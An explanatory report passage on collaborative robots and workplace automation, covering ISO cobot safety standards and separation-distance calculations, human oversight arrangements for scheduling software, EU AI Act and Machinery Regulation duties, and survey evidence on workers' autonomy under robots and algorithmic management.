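Hand guiding is closest to the original cobot. Power and force limiting is usually associated with the powered arms. ISO/TS 15066 includes pressure and force limits for different parts of the body, based on research into when contact begins to hurt. For a hand caught against a surface, the force limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

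In 2025 ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and incorporated much of the specification. The standard has one part for robot manufacturers and one for integrators, the companies that build robots into a workplace. The revision keeps hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting as ways to make shared work safe. The monitored stop, renamed "monitored standstill", is now a general safety function rather than a separate collaborative method.

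ISO also replaced the idea of a collaborative robot with that of a "collaborative application". An arm that presses gently enough to be safe with a rubber gripper can still cut someone if it holds a knife, so integrators have to assess the arm, tool, part and workplace together. A technical support worker at a cobot manufacturer had similarly told Cheon and colleagues that she considered the term "collaborative robot" incorrect and preferred "collaborative operation".

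For separation monitoring, the integrator has to calculate how close a person can come before the robot must begin to stop. ISO/TS 15066 adds up the distances that the person and the robot could cover in the meantime, allowing for speeds that change during the stop, and then adds safety margins. If the person's speed stays constant, and so does the robot's until it brakes, the calculation reduces to:

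S = v<sub>h</sub>(T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>·T<sub>r</sub> + B + C + Z

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The minimum distance between person and robot | To be calculated |
| v<sub>h</sub> | The person's speed towards the robot, taken as 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure it | 1.6 m/s |
| T<sub>r</sub> | The time the system takes to detect her and signal the robot to stop | 0.1 s |
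| T<sub>s</sub> | The time the robot then takes to stop | 0.3 s |
| v<sub>r</sub> | The robot's speed towards the person before it brakes | 1.0 m/s |
| B | The distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z | The uncertainty about where the person and the robot are, which the specification splits into a separate term for each | 0.05 m |

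Suppose the factory with the broken press puts a robot arm with these values beside its other press. The operator could cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot moves 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake. With the remaining terms, S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.04 metres. Her movement accounts for more than half of that, because the calculation assumes that she keeps walking towards the robot until it stops.

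A slower robot can work closer to her. If the arm moved at 0.25 metres per second and could stop in 0.1 seconds, travelling about a centimetre as it did so, the distance would fall to roughly half a metre. Many systems therefore slow the robot as a worker approaches and stop it only if she comes closer. In one plant that Cheon and colleagues describe, the robots slowed whenever an employee crossed a striped line on the floor. In another, they slowed to a "safe collaborative speed" when a worker reached through a light curtain, and stayed at that speed until the worker moved away.

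The operator can therefore slow the robot by walking up to it, but this doesn't give her a right to set its pace. If she steps over the line to check a part when 200 are due, she delays the order, and her manager may tell her to stay back. The formula doesn't include who chose the task, who decided the order of the steps or whether she may ask for a slower cycle, so a robot could meet every limit in the standard even if its program determined each of her movements.

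The safety formula only has to prevent collisions, and it doesn't settle who makes decisions. Engineers can measure a robot's stopping time, but decision rights depend on the employer, collective agreements and laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation, so a company can't present a safety certificate as evidence that its workers are in charge. Most protective measures for collaborative robots (cobots) address physical hazards, although working with a cobot can also affect mental well-being. *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems*, from the Centre for Work Health and Safety, an Australian government body, treats cobot safety as a socio-technical subject and combines a review of standards and research with interviews across the cobot industry.

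### What factories do with their cobots

Michaelis and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, interviewed nine manufacturing experts about cobots. Most of the uses the experts described required only simple interactions, such as pressing a start or stop button. Companies seldom moved a cobot from one job to another, although cobot makers advertise this flexibility. The experts thought that closer collaboration still required traditional robotics skills, so Michaelis and colleagues recommended better programming tools and training.

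Nine interviews can't establish how common these uses are across industry, but they suggest that a lack of skills is one reason for them. Safety may be another, because the easiest way to show that a robot won't hit anyone is to give people little reason to go near it. Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues also interviewed nine experts and found that they put safety first when designing and monitoring cobot applications.

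Cheon and colleagues drew on more material, though much of it came from companies that sell robots. They analysed 115 customer stories, 86 published by Universal Robots and 29 by Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes driverless transport robots. They also interviewed 14 people and visited two Danish factories. One of the factories makes actuators and has more than 2,000 employees. A project engineer there said most of its robot installations had turned out to be "a robot standing alone and handling parts", work that an ordinary industrial robot could have done.

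Their most detailed example is a welder they call Margot, at a metalworking company with fewer than 50 employees. Before the robot came, she placed the pieces of a metal ring on a table, clamped them and welded them at intervals she chose according to the ring's size, turning the table by hand after each weld. Now she clamps the pieces, steps behind a protective curtain, checks the settings on a tablet and presses start. She waits 60 to 90 seconds while the robot welds at predefined points, then takes the ring away.

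The robot welds each ring only after Margot presses the button, and she can also adjust the settings. But the robot does the part of the job that she trained for, and its program determines how long she waits. Cheon and colleagues describe her new role as "robot supporter", which leaves her the preparation and the finishing. She has lost the most skilled physical work and gained some supervision, unlike Taylor's machinists, who kept the physical work but lost the planning.

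She and her colleagues also gained from the change. A production worker at the same company said he no longer sits in welding smoke, and the project manager said a 63-year-old employee had decided to work two more years because of the robot. At another company, an operator with no background in robotics learned to program the cobot in three days and found the work less monotonous. Programming it gave him real influence over what the robot does, like the lathe operators for whom Rosenbrock designed his software. A production manager elsewhere said that anyone who can use a smartphone can run the robot. This opens the job to more people, so employers can also replace operators more easily.

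Cheon and colleagues call the general pattern "bounded collaboration", because the promised collaboration happens only partly or occasionally. One marketing manager said it happens when the worker sets up the robot at the start of a job and checks the quality at the end. In between, the robot may run by itself for hours. For the project engineer at the actuator factory, a robot was collaborative if an operator could step in, fix a fault and leave within 20 seconds instead of two minutes. Cheon and colleagues class most of these arrangements as "adaptive tool use", like driving with cruise control. But they observed that workers have to adapt to the robot's pace and space, which a carpenter doesn't have to do for a saw.

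Several companies had involved workers before the robots arrived, as advocates of human-centred design recommend. The managers valued these workers mainly as "ambassadors" who would reassure their colleagues. One project engineer said their involvement was useful even if they didn't contribute "the big things", because others on the shop floor would believe them more readily than him. These workers may improve the installation, but the company has already decided without them to buy the robot.

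Only two of the 14 people interviewed were production workers, and the customer stories mostly quote managers. Cheon and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their findings because Danish workplaces have flat hierarchies in which everyone can speak up. That is not very convincing, since the customer stories came from 29 countries. They admit, more persuasively, that as outsiders to manufacturing they might have missed conflicts between workers and managers. Still, the marketing material probably exaggerates how well people and robots work together, so the fact that it shows so little close collaboration suggests that such collaboration is rare.

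Other studies found more varied effects. Pietrykowski and Folster (2019), in *Boundary Crossings*, compared three car-industry firms that had introduced cobots to deal with labour shortages, poor quality or waste. The effects on workers' agency, roughly their capacity to act and make choices at work, ranged from displacing it from certain tasks to enhancing or expanding it. The structure of each workplace influenced these effects. This is consistent with the evidence on machinery from the Durham coal crews, although three cases are too few to separate the influence of the workplace from that of the task.

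People in one factory may also see the same robot differently. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) studied Baxter, a two-armed robot with eyes on a screen, in three plants. The operators who worked with it every day treated it partly as a person who could have "bad days", while managers and maintenance staff saw it as equipment. Calling a robot a colleague therefore doesn't show that it has any authority, or that the operator has lost hers. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022), based on 14 interviews with six cobot operators at a Danish manufacturer, looked beyond the individual operator to how employees interact around the robots. For example, whether an operator can leave her station to help someone else depends on how long the robot can run without her.

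Much of the research is about how to get workers to accept cobots. Trinkwalder (2025), for instance, used eight observations and 27 interviews at a healthcare company in Germany to identify conditions that favour acceptance. These findings are useful to a company that has bought a robot, but workers can accept a robot without having any say in what it does.

Cobots remain a minority of industrial robots. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, which reports data from the International Federation of Robotics, puts cobot sales in 2024 at more than 64,500, up 13% in a year. That is nearly 12% of the 542,076 industrial robots counted for the federation in Christopher Müller's *World Robotics 2025* (2025). The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and that the total in operation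 reached 5 million, but it gives no separate figure for cobots. Since the 12% is a share of sales and many cobots work alone, the share of robots that collaborate with someone could be much smaller. However, some conventional robots with suitable sensors also collaborate with people.

### Robots that learn their movements

An engineer who programs a conventional cobot specifies the arm's positions and their order. With learned control, a neural network generates the movements from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Developers train such networks partly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and often start from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind, and Helix, from the US company Figure, both appeared in early 2025 and work roughly this way.

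The fitter with the pump housings could then ask the arm for the small cover before the large one, even if no engineer had planned for that order. This would give her some control over the sequence, which a fixed program doesn't. But she would know less about the arm's next move, because nobody had specified its path. The arm would also have to interpret requests such as "get the next one ready". Software agents that plan production have the same problem.

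A separate safety controller can still limit the arm's speed and force, whatever movement the network generates, so the separation formula remains usable as long as the integrator knows how quickly the arm can stop. Assessing the whole application is harder because an integrator can examine one gripper and one part in advance, but not every object a worker might ask the robot to pick up. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, published in January 2026, warned that greater autonomy makes robots harder to test and validate.

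The federation also wrote that humanoids, roughly human-shaped robots, still had to prove their reliability in industry. By then some had done months of factory work. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) describes a humanoid that loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a plant in South Carolina. It handled more than 90,000 parts over about 1,250 hours. The job had a fixed cycle time, so the production line set the robot's pace as it would have set a worker's. Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit has moved plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024, in an area separate from human staff.

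Keeping people away from a two-legged robot protects them if it falls. An arm bolted to the floor can usually make itself safe by stopping, and brakes hold it in place if the power fails. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it may fall over if someone cuts the power. A robot 1.7 metres tall could hit a person standing 1.5 metres away, well outside the 1.04 metres calculated for the arm. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Without an accepted method for showing that a humanoid is safe beside people, an integrator's simplest option is to keep people out of its reach, which is the isolation Peshkin and Colgate had set out to avoid.

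## How is a human kept in the loop, and what does European law demand?

A fence protects people from a robot's movements, but not from bad decisions by the software that runs the robot or plans its work. To catch those, a company has to keep somebody involved. A person can approve each action beforehand, or watch the system and veto what looks wrong. The system can also refer uncertain cases to a person, or work by itself within limits that somebody set in advance.

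Suppose the factory with the two presses buys a scheduler, a program that keeps rescheduling jobs, machines and deliveries as orders and faults come in. The factory could use any of these arrangements, and each would require something different of the planner.

### Approval, veto, escalation and limits

With approval before action, the scheduler queues a proposed change, such as moving an order to the second press, and nothing happens until the planner accepts, amends or rejects it. She needs to see which orders would move, which customers would wait longer, what data the scheduler used and what would happen if she refused. She also needs knowledge of her own, such as the customer's complaint from March, because without it she can only check whether the proposal is consistent with the data behind it.

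Approval fails when proposals arrive faster than the operator can check them. She may start clicking "accept" without looking and become a trivial monitor. Or an engineer may shorten the queue by letting the scheduler go ahead if she hasn't answered within ten minutes, which leaves her with only a veto even though the screen still shows an approval request.

In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision, and associates real authority with the worker's judgement of the context. But a planner who knows only what the scheduling program shows her has formal authority and little real authority, because the program and the people who designed its screen largely control what she decides. Companies have little research to guide them on this. Of the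 120 papers on AI and workplace design that Espinal Maya reviewed, 87 dealt with workers' psychological and social conditions, and only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

Under supervision with a veto, the scheduler announces a change, waits for a set time and then makes it unless the planner objects. She has to see the current state of the plant, the scheduler's next action, the time left and what will happen if she stops it. She must notice, understand, decide and act before the change becomes irreversible. If the scheduler waits five minutes before sending a job to an outside supplier, and she needs two minutes to notice the message, two to understand it and half a minute to cancel, she has 30 seconds to spare. When a robot arm is about to hit someone, there is less than a second to react, so engineers have to rely on an automatic stop.

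With a veto, silence counts as agreement, so the log may look the same whether the planner approved of a change, overlooked it or was away. Bainbridge's warning that attention fades quickly applies here too. Stopping also has a drawback for the planner, who may have to explain lost output after a false alarm. And because a stop can cause damage, as with the glass furnace, the designers have to define a safe state and test whether the plant reaches it.

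With escalation, the scheduler estimates how likely each change is to be right. It makes the change itself if the estimate is above a threshold, say 95%, and otherwise passes the decision to the planner. Until she answers, it has to do something harmless, such as leaving the order where it is. She needs to see why the case is doubtful and what the scheduler has already done. Each case will probably take her longer than an ordinary approval, because it is harder and she hasn't followed the events that led to it.

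Escalation works only if the scheduler's confidence estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 changes rated at 95% turn out to be right. If a clerk enters the setup time for the second press as 5 minutes instead of 50, the scheduler will rate every schedule based on that figure as sound and won't refer it to the planner. Doubtful cases also tend to come in bursts. When a press fails, dozens of orders may need attention at once, just when the planner is busiest. A manager who finds the referrals annoying can lower the confidence threshold, and the scheduler will then seem more capable although it makes the same mistakes.

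With limits set in advance, the person decides before the scheduler starts. A manager might forbid any purchase above €2,000 or any delay to a hospital's order, and separate software blocks or escalates whatever breaks these rules. The manager needs to see what the limits would allow, perhaps by running last year's orders through the scheduler, and later how often the scheduler comes close to them. These checks may take days, but they don't hold up the scheduler's decisions. Because the scheduler can act at full speed within the limits, this is the only one of these arrangements suited to very fast decisions.

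Limits fail in situations nobody foresaw. A €2,000 limit on each purchase still permits five purchases of €1,900 in one afternoon, or €9,500 in total. Limits also go out of date as prices and customers change. Many factories will therefore want to combine firm limits on anything dangerous or expensive with escalation for doubtful cases and a veto over the rest. They still have to work out whether the planner has enough time to handle the escalated cases and use her veto.

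### 240 changes in a shift

In an invented example, the scheduler proposes 240 changes in an eight-hour shift, of which 2%, or 4.8 on average, are wrong. The planner needs 3 minutes to check a change properly, and she finds 90% of the errors among the changes she checks.

A new change arrives every 2 minutes, so she falls behind from the start. She can check 160 in the shift if she does nothing else and takes no breaks. If she picks them at random, they contain about 3.2 errors, of which she misses 0.3. The 80 changes she never opens contain another 1.6, so about 1.9 errors go undetected.

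A filter could direct her to the riskier changes. If it flags 48 changes that contain 80% of the errors, she can check them all in 2 hours and 24 minutes. She misses about 0.4 errors among these and nearly 1.0 among the unflagged changes, so about 1.3 slip through. That is fewer than without the filter, and the review takes less than a third of the time.

The reviewer misses E × (1 − s × d) errors, where E is the total number of errors, s is the share of errors that are in the changes she checks, and d is the share of those that she finds.

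| What the planner checks | s | d | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 changes at random | 67% | 90% | 1.9 |
| The 48 flagged changes | 80% | 90% | 1.3 |
| The 48 flagged changes, then 112 others | 92% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 48 changes from a worse filter, which flags only half the errors | 50% | 90% | 2.6 |
| All 240, at 2 minutes each, if haste lowers her success rate to 70% | 100% | 70% | 1.4 |

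The result depends heavily on the filter. If it catches less than two thirds of the errors, the planner does better by spending the whole shift on random checks. A filter that uses the same data as the scheduler may also miss the same mistakes, such as a wrong setup time. Checking every change quickly is better than checking 160 properly, as long as she still finds more than 60% of the errors. The calculation doesn't show whether a person can do that when 98 of every 100 proposals are right.

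The result also depends on what happens to the 80 changes she never opens. The figure of 1.9 errors applies if they go ahead, as they would under a veto. If every change needs her approval, only 0.3 errors slip through, but the factory loses about 78 good changes. She will also reject some good changes by mistake. If she rejects 5% of the good changes she opens, she throws out about eight in a shift of random checks, while catching about three errors.

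These figures don't measure the harm an error causes, which can range from a delayed box of screws to an untrained worker being sent to a press. Errors can also come in groups, so one wrong entry might cause 30 bad changes after several faultless days. A manager would therefore do better to sort the changes by their possible consequences before deciding how many the planner can handle.

### When the person in the loop is a measurement

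Researchers on Industry 5.0 also use "human-in-the-loop" in a sense that does not require anyone to make a decision. In a thermostat's control loop, a sensor measures the temperature of a room and a heater responds, so the room is part of the loop. A worker who wears a sensor can be part of a loop in the same way, with a system responding to the sensor's measurements.

Both meanings appear in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a September 2026 survey by Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo. One definition it cites has the system recommend an action while the operator keeps the final authority. According to the survey, though, Industry 5.0 requires such systems to continuously sense a worker's physical and mental state and respond to it. Wearable sensors record her heartbeat, the electrical activity of her skin and muscles, or her movements, while cameras estimate the angles of her joints. Software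 then estimates her fatigue, mental load or risk of injury. In principle, a scheduler could use the estimate to slow the line, give her a break or pass a heavy job to a robot.

Pereira and colleagues, who based the survey on a core of 39 papers, found no publicly documented and validated system that connects live readings of workers to scheduling decisions and also takes in the workers' responses. Some systems do part of this. One project used wearable sensors to predict fatigue among 43 workers in a real factory, but its dashboard couldn't use the score to change anyone's work. Another analysed recorded video of one operator and moved the most strenuous tasks to cobots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%. That redesign was permanent and couldn't respond to how she felt on a particular day. A third system adjusts production as it runs and lets people override it, but it measures only machines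 and workpieces. Because the survey covers only published, peer-reviewed research, companies may be using systems it missed.

A production line that adapts to fatigue could prevent injuries, but the employer would have to monitor workers' bodies throughout the shift. Heart-rate records might hint at an illness, a pregnancy or a late night, and could show a manager who tires first. Pereira and colleagues warn that if a system uses such readings to change workers' tasks without transparency, workers may fear for their privacy and their jobs. They treat this mainly as a problem of trust, but workers may have good reason for distrust if their employer can use the same data to choose whom to dismiss, and a clearer explanation wouldn't remove that reason.

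The readings can also be wrong. The fatigue predictions from the 43 workers became much less accurate when the researchers applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. The survey reports that there is no reliable way yet to measure mental load across different workplaces. Suppose a worker's heart is beating fast because she has just run up the stairs, and the line slows in response. If she is on piecework, she loses money. She is "in the loop" in the thermostat's sense, but she needs a right to reject the change.

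Pereira and colleagues do propose such a right. Their design has four layers, which sense the worker's state, decide on a change, explain it and collect feedback. Workers could override a change before it takes effect, and the company would consult them before introducing the system. The explanations would be plain instructions, such as "lower the bench 85 cm", rather than technical data. Taken literally, that instruction would put an ordinary workbench almost on the floor, which shows why a worker should be free to refuse.

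A simpler option is to show the reading only to the worker and let her decide whether to ask for a break. The wristband is then a tool in the ordinary sense, and the employer gets no data. An automatic response is easier to justify when her fatigue endangers others, for example if she drives a crane. That danger is a reason to stop the crane, but it would not justify storing her heart rate.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, classify fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban therefore covers a wristband that alerts a supervisor when a worker is angry, but not one that detects tiredness. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives health data special protection, and European data protection authorities doubt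 that employees can usually refuse consent freely.

### What the AI Act asks of makers and employers

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain uses and safety functions. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The current wording of the provider's duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

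- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

This list covers much of what a planner needs to use a veto, but not how long she should have for each decision or how many she can reasonably handle. If the scheduler were a high-risk system, its provider could supply good explanations and a working stop button, and the factory could still give her 240 changes a shift. The strongest objection to that workload would rest on the word "effectively" in Article 14, since a person who can't open a third of the changes is hardly overseeing them all effectively. It is unclear how far an authority or a court would accept that argument.

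Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using such a system at work, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

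"Authority" is the most important of these words because it comes closest to a decision right. It rules out an overseer as powerless as Ofqual's advisory group. The duty to inform workers is weaker, since a company can inform people about a decision it has already made. The Act doesn't replace the stronger rights that German works councils have under national law.

### Machines that learn, and machines that drive themselves

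The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It concerns the design of machines, so most of its duties fall on manufacturers. Some of its rules address "self-evolving behaviour", which can change after a machine leaves the factory, typically through machine learning.

Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer has to consider how it might develop and assess the risks. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the operator nor the machine's learning may alter them in a way that could create a hazard. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A learning system that performs a safety function needs an independent assessment before sale.

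This is the method of setting limits in advance, and an engineer at the manufacturer sets them. Where relevant, the machine must tell the operator what it is going to do and why, in a way she can understand. It must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove to the authorities that the machine complies. A works council that wanted to know why a robot had or hadn't stopped would need another legal basis to see those records.

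The Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles address two older criticisms of automation. To reduce fatigue and stress, they include avoiding a work rate set by the machine, which was Marx's complaint, and avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which was Bainbridge's. The regulation also requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. This is sensible when an operator might otherwise reach into a press, but it makes less human involvement the normal aim of machine design.

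Special rules apply to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift. Where relevant, it must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information remotely and order the machine only to stop, start or move to a safe position. The supervisor can give these orders only when she can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The information must give her a complete and accurate view and alert her to present or approaching danger.

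The forklift can't operate if the supervisory function is off. The connection has to be active, but nobody has to watch constantly, because the Machinery Regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance". The Regulation sets no time limit for the supervisor's response. The forklift's control system must keep performing its safety functions even while it follows her orders, and the forklift must work in a protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. The supervisor can use this function to keep the forklift from working, but not to send it to a different shelf; someone else, or another program, makes that decision.

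### Which industrial systems the law covers, and from when

In July 2026 the EU amended both laws. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, critical infrastructure and biometrics. For AI in products under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

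Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI that is part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives anti-collision devices and cameras that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. It says the change reorganises duties rather than removing them, but notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

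| Industrial system | Rules on human oversight or control | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or evaluates their performance | AI Act, including the deployer's duties | 2 December 2027 |
| AI used as a safety component in running an electricity, gas or water supply | AI Act, including the deployer's duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Learning vision system that stops a robot when someone approaches | Machinery Regulation, then added requirements based on the AI Act | 20 January 2027, then by 2 August 2028 |
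| Driverless forklift | Machinery Regulation, including supervision where relevant | 20 January 2027 |
| Scheduler that only arranges jobs and machines | Usually none of these | None |

The last row matters most for factories, because planning software makes many of their daily decisions. Under the 2026 amendments, AI doesn't count as a safety component if a company uses it solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimisation, automation or quality control. It does count if its failure would endanger people. The high-risk rules therefore don't normally apply to the scheduler with 240 changes. If it starts giving urgent jobs to workers with the best record of accepting overtime, it probably falls under the employment rules. A provider can sometimes exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people.

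Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Until July, they had to make their best efforts to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The new rule states that they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

The amendments also leave a gap in employers' duties. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and some of the provider's other duties, but not Article 26. Machines will therefore have to be designed for human oversight, but the new requirements need not oblige the factory to give the overseer any authority. Other EU law still requires employers to train workers to use machines safely, but this duty doesn't require employers to let workers overrule a machine.

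*Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments extend this rule to later units of the same model. So a company could buy new copies of old performance-rating software in 2029 without taking on these duties, as long as the design stayed the same.

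### Must a person decide, or only be able to intervene?

For nearly all industrial systems, the law requires only that a person can intervene. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override or stop a high-risk system, but nobody has to approve each action. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a deliberate human action to start a machine, but a machine in automatic mode may start or restart by itself if this creates no danger.

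Other EU laws sometimes require a human decision. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as dismissal. The EU's directive on platform work directly requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform, such as a delivery rider. Legislators could therefore have written such a rule for factories, but chose not to.

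There are good reasons for that choice. If a person had to approve every action, a machine couldn't stop in time to save someone's hand. The 240 changes also show that compulsory approval can produce many signatures with very little checking. A planner with the time and authority to reject a few important changes may have more influence than one who has to sign every change.

But a power to intervene can be just as empty, and the AI Act does little to distinguish a real power from an empty one. It would help if companies had to record how many decisions each overseer faced, how long she spent on them and how often she changed the result. The records would have to be used to assess the system's workload, not to rate the overseers. They could still show when checks were rushed. If a factory's log showed 240 approvals in a shift at ten seconds each, the oversight would have taken 40 minutes,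 when proper checks would have needed 12 hours.

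## Do people in automated workplaces decide in practice?

An approval log shows how many seconds a planner spent on each decision, but not how much say she has in the rest of her job. Researchers usually learn this by asking workers. The broadest source is the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, the eighth in a series from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life. Interviewers spoke to more than 36,600 people in 35 countries for about 45 minutes each.

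### Robots and discretion

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) used three earlier rounds of the survey, from 2010, 2015 and 2021. It measured autonomy by whether workers could choose or change their methods, their speed and the order of their tasks. It compared their answers with the growth in industrial robots per worker in 14 industries and 20 countries.

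A simple correlation could mislead, because a company in trouble might buy robots and tighten control over workers at the same time. Nikolova and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's growth in robots from the spread of robots through the same industry in other countries, and related only this predicted growth to workers' answers. Doubling robotisation lowered workers' autonomy by 1% and their sense of doing meaningful work by 0.9%.

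They argue that these small effects add up, and calculate that autonomy in the food industry would fall by 7.5% if it used as many robots per worker as the car industry. But they got this figure by multiplying the 1% effect of one doubling by 7.5. Going from the food industry's 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car industry's 629 takes only about three doublings, so the loss would be closer to 3%.

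People with repetitive tasks accounted for the whole average loss of autonomy, while the loss of meaning was similar across groups. Working with a computer cancelled out the loss of autonomy, and higher education reduced it. Nikolova and colleagues take computer use as a sign that the worker controls the machine, but workers can also receive their instructions through a computer.

Barrett and colleagues (2012) studied a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense medicines. The pharmacists gained time to advise patients. Their assistants, who had needed to know where every medicine belonged, now loaded the robot by following its instructions. The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they were allowed to repair it, even when an assistant knew how. The robot gave some people more to decide and others less, partly because of the rule about who could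 repair it.

In the 2021 data, however, workers had more autonomy where there were more robots. Workers may have learned to use the machines to their advantage, but the sample had also changed. Interviewers worked by telephone during the pandemic, and 54% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, compared with about 30% in the earlier rounds. The study also can't identify which respondents worked with robots, and it leaves out anyone who had lost a job to one. An earlier study it cites, by Antón and colleagues (2022), found that robots made work more intense between 1995 and 2005 but didn't affect workers' skills or discretion. Overall, the evidence points to a small average loss of autonomy, mostly among people whose work was already repetitive.

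### Programs that hand out the work

Unlike robots, which take over physical tasks, algorithmic management takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, setting hours and checking performance. The practice began on platforms for drivers and couriers but has spread to ordinary workplaces. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses the 2024 survey, reports that computer programs monitor the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocate tasks to 18% and determine the working hours of 10%.

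The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran its own survey in 2024 and 2025, in which 21% of workers got their tasks automatically and 24% their schedules (*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU*, 2025). The two surveys nearly agree on tasks but differ by more than a factor of two on hours. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) also noted inconsistencies between surveys of algorithmic management. One possible reason is that a program produces many rosters but a supervisor can still correct them, so workers could reasonably disagree about whether the program "determines" their hours.

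EPRS found that most of these systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but that work often becomes more intense despite the human oversight. A supervisor's right to correct a roster keeps a human in the loop, but it doesn't give the workers on the roster any say in their shifts.

The JRC found that "algorithmic direction", in which software sets shifts, instructions, tasks or pace, is most common among industrial operators. Managers and professionals are among those least subject to it. Transport has the highest level of any sector, and levels are also high in manufacturing and health care.

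Some of these programs do more harm than others. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the JRC's survey and found that reduced discretion was most strongly linked to software that controls how people carry out a task and how fast. Outcomes were worse for people subject to several such practices at once. In Eurofound's data, automatic task allocation changed jobs the most, by adding some tasks, removing others and increasing contact with colleagues, but it had the weakest link with job strain. Performance monitoring had the most consistent links with poor health and well-being.

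Eurofound also found that employees under algorithmic management more often say technology sets their pace, and that machines and performance targets have more influence on how fast they work. Across the 2024 survey, industry had the most workers whose pace depended on three or more factors, and Eurofound notes that automatic systems often drove that pace. Marx's complaint that factory workers have to follow the machine therefore still applies. However, these are associations from a single round of interviews, and companies that already supervised people closely may have been more likely to buy the software.

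However, workers in the surveys more often report that technology creates tasks than that it removes them. According to Eurofound, people who use generative AI have less monotonous work and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work, which is a real decision. This is especially true of professionals and managers, who already had more discretion.

### When people overrule the program

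Surveys record how much discretion people think they have. A few experiments have measured what happens when they use it.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. A program specified which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items, and the packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the program lacked and found a better solution. At other times they took a larger box because the prescribed arrangement was too awkward. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

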